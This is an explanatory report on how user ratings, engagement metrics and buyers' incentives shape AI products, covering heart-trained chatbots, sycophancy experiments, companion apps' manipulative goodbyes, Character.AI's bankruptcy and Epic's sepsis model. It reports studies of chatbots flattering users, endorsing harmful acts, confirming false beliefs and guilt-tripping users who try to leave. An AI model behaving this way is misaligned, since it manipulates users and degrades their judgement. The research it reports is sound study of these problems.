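The heart predictor gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom like being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter the examples behind this bias out of the training data, with little success. They left most of them in and relied on the separate safety reward to prevent unsafe answers. So users can push a model towards unsafe answers even if few of them want an unsafe product, as long as they give more hearts to answers than to refusals and the company trains on the hearts.

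The farewells came from a different quirk in the data. People tended to give hearts at the end of a good conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training reproduced the goodbyes without the good conversations that had earned the hearts. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them well and signed off, and did so again after every further message. The goodbyes are a correlated trait, and they show that training on users' approval need not produce a chatbot that tries to keep people talking.

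Apart from the goodbyes, the visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not test whether the versions trained on hearts agreed more readily with users' mistakes, so their experiment is evidence that users reward warmth, but not that they reward sycophancy.

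### From hearts to retention

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, which Han and colleagues defined as using Meta AI at some point between 8 and 14 days after the first day. They compared new users, controlling for how many prompts each sent on the first day and how often each asked for images. Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 31.6% stay.

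This is a correlation across users, and it may have little to do with the model. Someone who arrives enthusiastic will probably give hearts and also come back, whichever version they get. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the training would have a tiny effect. The aggressive version raised the share of messages that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, far less than a ten-percentage-point increase. If the first-day ratio also counts hearts per message, that change would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues give no retention figures for the three versions, and they warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

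The researchers could predict the hearts themselves very well. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model, none trained for hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts when that version was A/B tested. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, and even 0.80 is high. A developer with such a predictor can estimate how users will react to a version before any user sees it, which could also help forecast selection pressure.

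The predictor is probably less reliable once a company trains a model to score well on it, because the model can then exploit the predictor's mistakes. For the two versions trained on hearts, the predicted score rose 18% and 33%, while real hearts rose 9.7% and 28%. Both shortfalls are within the margin of error but are in the direction Goodhart's law suggests.

### What Claude's users rate highly

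*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether people give good ratings to conversations that could damage their judgement. The study, mainly from Anthropic, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with its model Claude during one week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince this person that the land is degraded scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs above the forest against their own beliefs, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

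A transcript rarely reveals what somebody really values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could have such an effect. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a delusion, for instance, or makes up information.
- **Value-judgement distortion:** the user leaves it to Claude to decide who is right or whether someone is a good person.
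- **Action distortion:** the user has Claude make decisions or write messages that depend on the user's own values.

Other Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", which kept the transcripts private. More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Where reality distortion potential was at least moderate, the user had usually asked Claude to confirm a belief and then built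 on its confirmation, and Claude had seldom invented things.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across topics.

Ratings were more mixed for conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. They were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on a value judgement that was not theirs, but above average when users appeared to have come to believe something false.

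The ratings were low partly because of how the researchers identified people who had acted against their values. They looked for signs such as regret, as when users said "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted and they had sent, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Most people who now believe in a conspiracy do not know that anything went wrong, and may well be grateful. So a company can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but harm they do not notice may raise a version's ratings. Complaints about HH also missed harm that users did not notice.

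None of this proves that people prefer to be disempowered. Nobody showed the same users a different response to the same message, so we can't know how they would have rated one. A thumbs-up covers a whole conversation, and a person in distress may have given it for Claude's kindness rather than its verdict on an ex-partner. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed any later regret. The results also may not carry over to other chatbots.

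It also matters whether a company trains on such ratings directly. Developers usually use a preference model instead, which is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of them. Selecting from more replies imitates stronger training. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, their share among the selected replies would have risen.

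The share barely changed. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that a preference model doesn't necessarily pass on the bias in raw thumbs ratings. The preference model also did not reduce the disempowering replies that Claude was already giving.

### How often models take the user's side

Observational data cannot separate the effect of a flattering reply from the effect of being the kind of person who asks for one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments that randomly assigned which participants received flattery. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do.

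The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a gap in percentage points. For general requests for advice, the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that humans endorsed the action in 39.1% of cases and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did, a gap of about 48 points. The Decoder also gives the gaps in percentage points, from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. The headline figure may be 49 rather than 48 because it averages the results of three tests, which were 48, 51 and 47.

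Cheng and colleagues calculated these rates only from replies that explicitly endorsed or criticised the action, because their automatic grader could not reliably sort the rest. This excluded 68.5% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in about 19% of all its replies, compared with about 12% for humans, and two of the smaller models did so no more often than humans. The results are stronger evidence that these models seldom criticise users than that they praise nearly everyone.

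The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o commended their intention to clean up. The third test used descriptions of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, and the models endorsed 47% of them on average.

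### What flattery does to people

The experiments had 2,405 participants. About two thirds imagined being in one of four disputes, each based on a post whose author the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified, and to stay polite in both cases.

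After the live conversations, people who had talked to the supportive version rated themselves as 25% more in the right than the other participants did, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also analysed participants' letters to the other person in the dispute, and found that 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

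People liked the version that had this effect on them. They rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

The main weakness is the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison. Participants who did not get flattery got a chatbot instructed to find them at fault. A preference for the flattering chatbot over this one does not show that people would also prefer it to a fair adviser. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as support.

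Participants also had trouble recognising flattery. In the live study, 7% of those who talked to the supportive version described it in their comments as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. So someone who wants honest advice may still choose the flattering chatbot because it seems fairer.

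Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, added a comparison with an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, the study's 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages that explained their thinking more fully.

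The default chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and how hard people thought. This suggests that companies have already adjusted their chatbots towards what people enjoy, though it doesn't show whether users' ratings caused the change. Reducing the flattery may be technically easy. Lee mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Whether a company keeps such an instruction depends on how its users respond.

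### Does the preference last?

Almost all of this evidence records people's reactions within minutes of a conversation. Someone who enjoys being told they are right may tire of it after a month, or may cancel their subscription after following bad advice. If so, companies that compete for long-term customers would have reason to make their chatbots more honest, and short experiments would exaggerate the pressure towards flattery.

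*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. All three chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. The researchers had to run each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

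Throughout those three weeks, participants with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards, than those with the neutral chatbot. They also felt more understood from the start, and that feeling grew faster than it did in the other group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

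They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small and on a secondary measure, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But a company would not see this kind of downside in its ratings, because users have no reason to blame the chatbot when they enjoy time with friends less.

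The trial gives less support to the idea that flattery keeps customers. About 16% of participants with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, and the chatbot's style made no significant difference to drop-out. But Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants, with a $10 bonus for finishing, so even people who disliked their chatbot had a reason to stay. The result is therefore weak evidence of what unpaid users would do.

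In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

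So there is demand for criticism, even after only a few minutes with a chatbot and on personal subjects, where validation is most welcome. No study has followed unpaid users for months and recorded which chatbot they keep. OpenAI's A/B test of HH came closer than any of these experiments because it measured whether people returned, but OpenAI has not published the details.

Long-term demand can correct flattery only where users eventually learn that the advice was bad, so its effect probably also depends on what people use a chatbot for. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* that developers who pursue engagement may sacrifice the truth that makes AI useful. Programmers can often detect that loss easily, because code that a chatbot wrongly praised will fail when they run it. Users have few such chances to check personal advice,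 and someone whom a chatbot wrongly told they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out.

Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting users choose a style would solve the problem, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic style. A choice would still help the other 45%, who would get the flattering version too if a company set a single default based on what most users prefer.

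## Companion chatbots: growth through attachment, then lawsuits and bankruptcy

Companion chatbots are apps in which people talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. The conversation itself is the product, so a companion has no separate task to fail at, as a coding assistant does. The companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, which tend to grow when people chat for longer and return more often, as people who feel attached to a chatbot do. A company that keeps whichever version retains users longest will therefore tend to select for attachment.

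### Replika

Replika, whose app lets people create a chatbot friend, was one of the companies using OpenAI's language model in 2020. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, as Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and sexual conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal feelings.

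This alarmed Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, because nobody had trained the model to provide therapy. She asked it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

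Replika lost a supplier because of OpenAI's decision, but the app kept running. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and users reported reactions resembling grief, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). A month later the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February, but not for newer users. Attached users got back something the company had withdrawn, as they did with GPT-4o two years later. The cut-off date suggests that Replika was responding to their attachment rather than to new evidence about safety, since long-standing users were probably the most dependent on the feature.

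### Chai's experiments on engagement

Chai Research, which runs a rival app, deliberately selected for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Chai started with a language model trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. At each turn, the model wrote four possible replies, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai did not retrain the language model on users' reactions.

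Chai's users had already supplied most of the reward model's training data by chatting. Irvine and colleagues tried three definitions of a good reply. The first required the user to send at least two more messages, the second required the user not to press the button for requesting a different reply, and the third required both. They gave each resulting version of the chatbot, and the version without a reward model, to a separate group of new users for 30 days.

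| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users normally remained after 30 days, the best version would keep about 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, and the gap exceeds the margins of error of about 4.5 points. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy even for retention, Chai's actual goal. Nobody measured whether users were better off. The paper is a rough draft with an X in place of some results, but it followed ordinary, unpaid users for a month, which none of the experiments on flattery did.

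The first definition also counts the last replies before a user leaves as bad, even if the user left to go to bed. A reply that stopped the user from leaving would therefore score better than a friendly goodbye. Meta's hearts had the opposite bias and produced a chatbot that said goodbye too often.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

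The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Across the five apps, it was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.

The audit does not show that any company trained its chatbot to do this. Users can write the characters themselves on several of the apps, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may produce a clingy lover without any commercial pressure. Chai had published a method for rewarding replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. But a company that tracks engagement has little reason to remove such replies if they increase it.

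To find out whether they do, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using the app. The neutral reply differed slightly between the two experiments.

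| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

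Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase at 14 times, but the base was tiny, so this amounts to about three more messages and 80 more seconds. Some of the increase also comes from ordinary conversational habit, since "one more thing", unlike "take care", invites the question "What is it?"

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about 75% of them the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite. After the chatbot described grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after eight in the evening.

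A company that counted only messages would keep all five manipulative replies. One that also tracked cancellations would probably drop the needy and coercive replies, because they made people much keener to quit. But it would keep the "one more thing" reply, which kept people chatting longest and produced no detectable increase in their wish to quit, even though they recognised it as manipulative. People stated these intentions after reading only a few lines, so actual cancellations might differ.

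### The case for companions

Flourish's replies suggest that a companion can let users leave. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one data set from that work, 314 people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Character.AI's users average two hours a day, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), and the benefit may not grow with heavier use and could even disappear.

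The other main argument is that adults are free to spend their evenings on games, novels or friendships that other people think are bad for them. The Replika users who said their companions helped with depression may have understood their own lives better than OpenAI's policy researchers did. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, made a more hopeful version of the case in an interview covered by PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'*. He expected that AI friends would add to real ones, and that people would use what they learned from chatbots in their other relationships.

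Respect for people's choices is a reason to let adults use companion chatbots, but it doesn't justify chatbots manipulating users who say goodbye. Those users have chosen to leave, and the chatbot's replies work by interfering with that choice. This argument is also much weaker for children, and most of Character.AI's legal trouble has involved children.

### Character.AI and its youngest users

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters, often modelled on celebrities or fiction, and publish them for others to talk to. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and by February 2025 it had 20 million monthly users. About half of them were born after 1997.

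In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to her lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and Character.AI neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. Early in 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, in states including Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports.

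Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Staff of New York's attorney general tested the service with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 and recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. The company disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices (Ryan, *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*).

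By then Character.AI had already given up part of its market. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the share of users affected at about 10%. Many teenagers were upset (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). Lawsuits and regulators had more influence on the decision than users' wishes or retention figures, which were both reasons to keep the chats.

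Under the restriction, under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters, Fortune (2025) reported, and the ban on chat depended on the company's new system for checking ages. A child misclassified as an adult could keep chatting.

### Why the money ran out

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure to bring in enough cash. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) says the filings describe a business that could not have lasted even without the legal problems.

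The accounts support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the chief executive's declaration to the court. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even with no legal or other costs, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. It actually lost $8 million to $9 million a month, and the published figures do not show how much of the difference was legal costs.

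Long conversations added to Character.AI's losses. A subscriber pays $9.99 a month however much they talk, but every reply uses computing power, and Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment* notes that some conversations went on for hours. With about 12 million monthly users, the company spent around 58 cents a month per user on computing and earned at most 44 cents. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for profit too, even though it made the app look successful to investors.

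Character.AI tried to close the gap. After its founders returned to Google in 2024, it stopped building its own models and began adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. It also moved to cheaper chips, cut staff, and added advertisements and in-app purchases. Computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to about $7 million in 2026, and revenue roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026. Users noticed more ads, tighter limits and different models. Cost had become a selection pressure on the product, and it probably worked against the quality of the conversations that had attracted users.

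The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI beyond the legal bills. They helped bring about the limits on under-18s, and may also have made it harder to raise money. Koebler points out that many AI companies have similar costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic cover theirs by raising new money, and Google and Meta can draw on advertising. With its losses, Character.AI needed continued support from investors, and a series of suits over children's deaths gave them a reason not to fund it.

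### What the new laws make expensive

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

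At Character.AI's best monthly revenue, about 190 average users would bring in $1,000 over a year. A few successful claims would matter little to a company of that size, but a fault that affected many children could cost it more than those children would ever bring in. This gives companies a reason to fix the fault or exclude minors altogether.

SB 243 does much less about attachment among adults. The August 2025 version of the bill would also have banned reward systems that encourage use and required regular audits, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Legislators dropped both provisions before passing it. The law adds no penalty when a companion answers an adult's goodbye with "one more thing" to prolong the conversation.

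California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have passed chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026). The same release describes Character.AI's service as an apparent violation of the states' existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices, so companies could face claims even in states without chatbot laws.

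### The sale

On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, had won the auction for its app and business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the bid was worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The sale needs a judge's approval. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the court had set a hearing for 7 December, but that on 3 December the states opposing the sale and a data watchdog assigned to review it asked for a week's delay.

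If the judge approves the sale, most of the product will outlast the company. The buyer would get the brand, website, apps and AI models, and adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. Disney would pay $20 million to license some of the technology and has agreed to hire at least 60 employees, most of the staff, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. The new owner would have paid a small fraction of the company's former value but would face the same computing bills, so it would still need to earn more from each user or spend less on them.

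Closing Character.AI would not necessarily have reduced manipulative farewells either. In the 2025 audit, PolyBuzz and Talkie used them about twice as often as Character.AI did. If Character.AI's users had moved to those apps, they would have encountered more manipulative farewells on average.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia object mainly to the transfer of private chats. The sale covers conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, though the company says it will not transfer those of users under 18. It also says it is selling a working platform, not data. According to the Oregon release, the terms offered in November put no limits on what a buyer could do with the chats, some of which concern self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

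Companion companies can use such records to lengthen conversations. When Irvine and colleagues trained Chai's reward model on ten times as many chat records, the gain in conversation length rose by about 11 percentage points. Character.AI's chats would let a new owner do the same with one of the largest collections of companion conversations.

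## Hospitals, insurers and public agencies: who buys the system and who bears its errors

In health care, one organisation often pays for an AI system, its staff or a contractor operates it, and patients suffer when it is wrong. Unlike someone who can delete a companion chatbot they dislike, a hospital patient cannot remove the software that monitors them for infection, and usually doesn't know which product the hospital has bought. The buyer decides whether to renew based on what it can see, so harm to patients affects that decision only if somebody records it.

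| System | Who chooses it | What the chooser sees easily | Who bears most of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Hospital | Price, number of alerts, staff complaints | Patients it misses, and nurses who answer false alarms |
| AI-written clinical notes | Hospital or clinic | Clinicians' time and satisfaction, revenue | Patients if notes are wrong, insurers and patients if bills are too high |
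| Estimates of how long a patient needs care | Insurer | Days of care it pays for, appeals | Patients refused care they need |
| Outside reviews of Medicare treatment | Federal agency | Spending, processing times, complaints | Patients and their doctors |

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculated a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that the model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)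 and that nobody monitored its performance across hospitals.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63.

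The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged the other 843, so a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with about 7% for all patients. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find one patient with sepsis whom they were not already treating promptly.

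Epic's figures were accurate by its own definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and ignored scores that came after an intervention. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and in which the model did no better than a coin toss. Its earlier accuracy had come partly from tests and treatment that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Epic had tested the model before release, but the test credited it with cases where it was too late to help.

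### Why hospitals kept it

Price and convenience probably mattered most. Epic did not charge for the model, which was already part of its records system, whereas a rival product needed a contract and technical work to connect it. Healthcare Innovation reported that the Michigan researchers blamed the model's spread on ease of integration and loose federal regulation.

Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that its "honor roll" programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily Epic's own. The payments still created a selection pressure towards using some sepsis model, and Epic's was free and already installed.

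Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis, which gives managers another reason to have a sepsis tool. But rewarding hospitals for having a tool does not favour accurate ones, and many hospitals never found out how accurate their tools were. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals which built their own models were more likely to test models locally than hospitals that relied on their records supplier, probably because building and testing take similar skills.

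Hospital staff noticed false alarms far more easily than missed cases. A nurse who answers ten false alarms in a shift can tell a manager. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears, and a doctor who diagnoses the patient later may never think about the software. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained about how many there were, not because anyone had counted the missed patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) supported the nurses' complaint. It found that total alerts rose by 43% in the weeks around each health system's first Covid-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

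There was also some evidence that the model helped. Epic told Becker's that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health, a health system, after it began using the model. The training and new procedures that hospitals introduce with a warning system could also cause such a fall. A randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland is better evidence, because some patients' clinicians saw the warnings and others' did not. MetroHealth ended the trial early and switched on the warnings for everyone, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Epic itself gives part of the credit to the team that responded to the warnings. A mediocre predictor may still help patients if it prompts a good team to see them sooner, so the 2021 validation alone was not enough for a hospital to decide whether to drop the model.

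### The second version

Epic released a redesigned sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, with alert thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

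| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, range across sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but staff would still need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would develop within 12 hours. Epic recommends ignoring scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, so the model could not have warned anyone about them. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

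The new version replaced the original slowly. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Even the University of Michigan, whose researchers had published the poor results in 2021, relied on the original for its alerts until it switched in late 2024.

TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports an October 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model for children, covering 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model missed 64% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. The researchers warned that hospitals might use it to satisfy screening requirements and gain a false sense of security. Epic answered that the study defined sepsis differently from the model, and that another children's hospital had given fluids faster after adopting the model.

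### AI that writes clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, which the clinician checks and signs. Clinicians are the main beneficiaries. They work for the buyer and can tell it whether the scribe helps, unlike patients whose sepsis a model fails to detect.

Randomised trials suggest that AI scribes often help clinicians, though not by much. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two commercial scribes or to none. Nabla cut the time spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with the control group. Microsoft's DAX made no clear difference to time, while surveys suggested slightly less burnout with both products. Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin and found lower burnout scores and about half an hour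 less documentation a day. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers about burnout.

A hospital that ran its own trial could keep the product that saved time and drop the one that did not. Selection would then work as intended, because time saved is close to the benefit the hospital wanted. But the notes these products produce also determine how much the hospital can charge.

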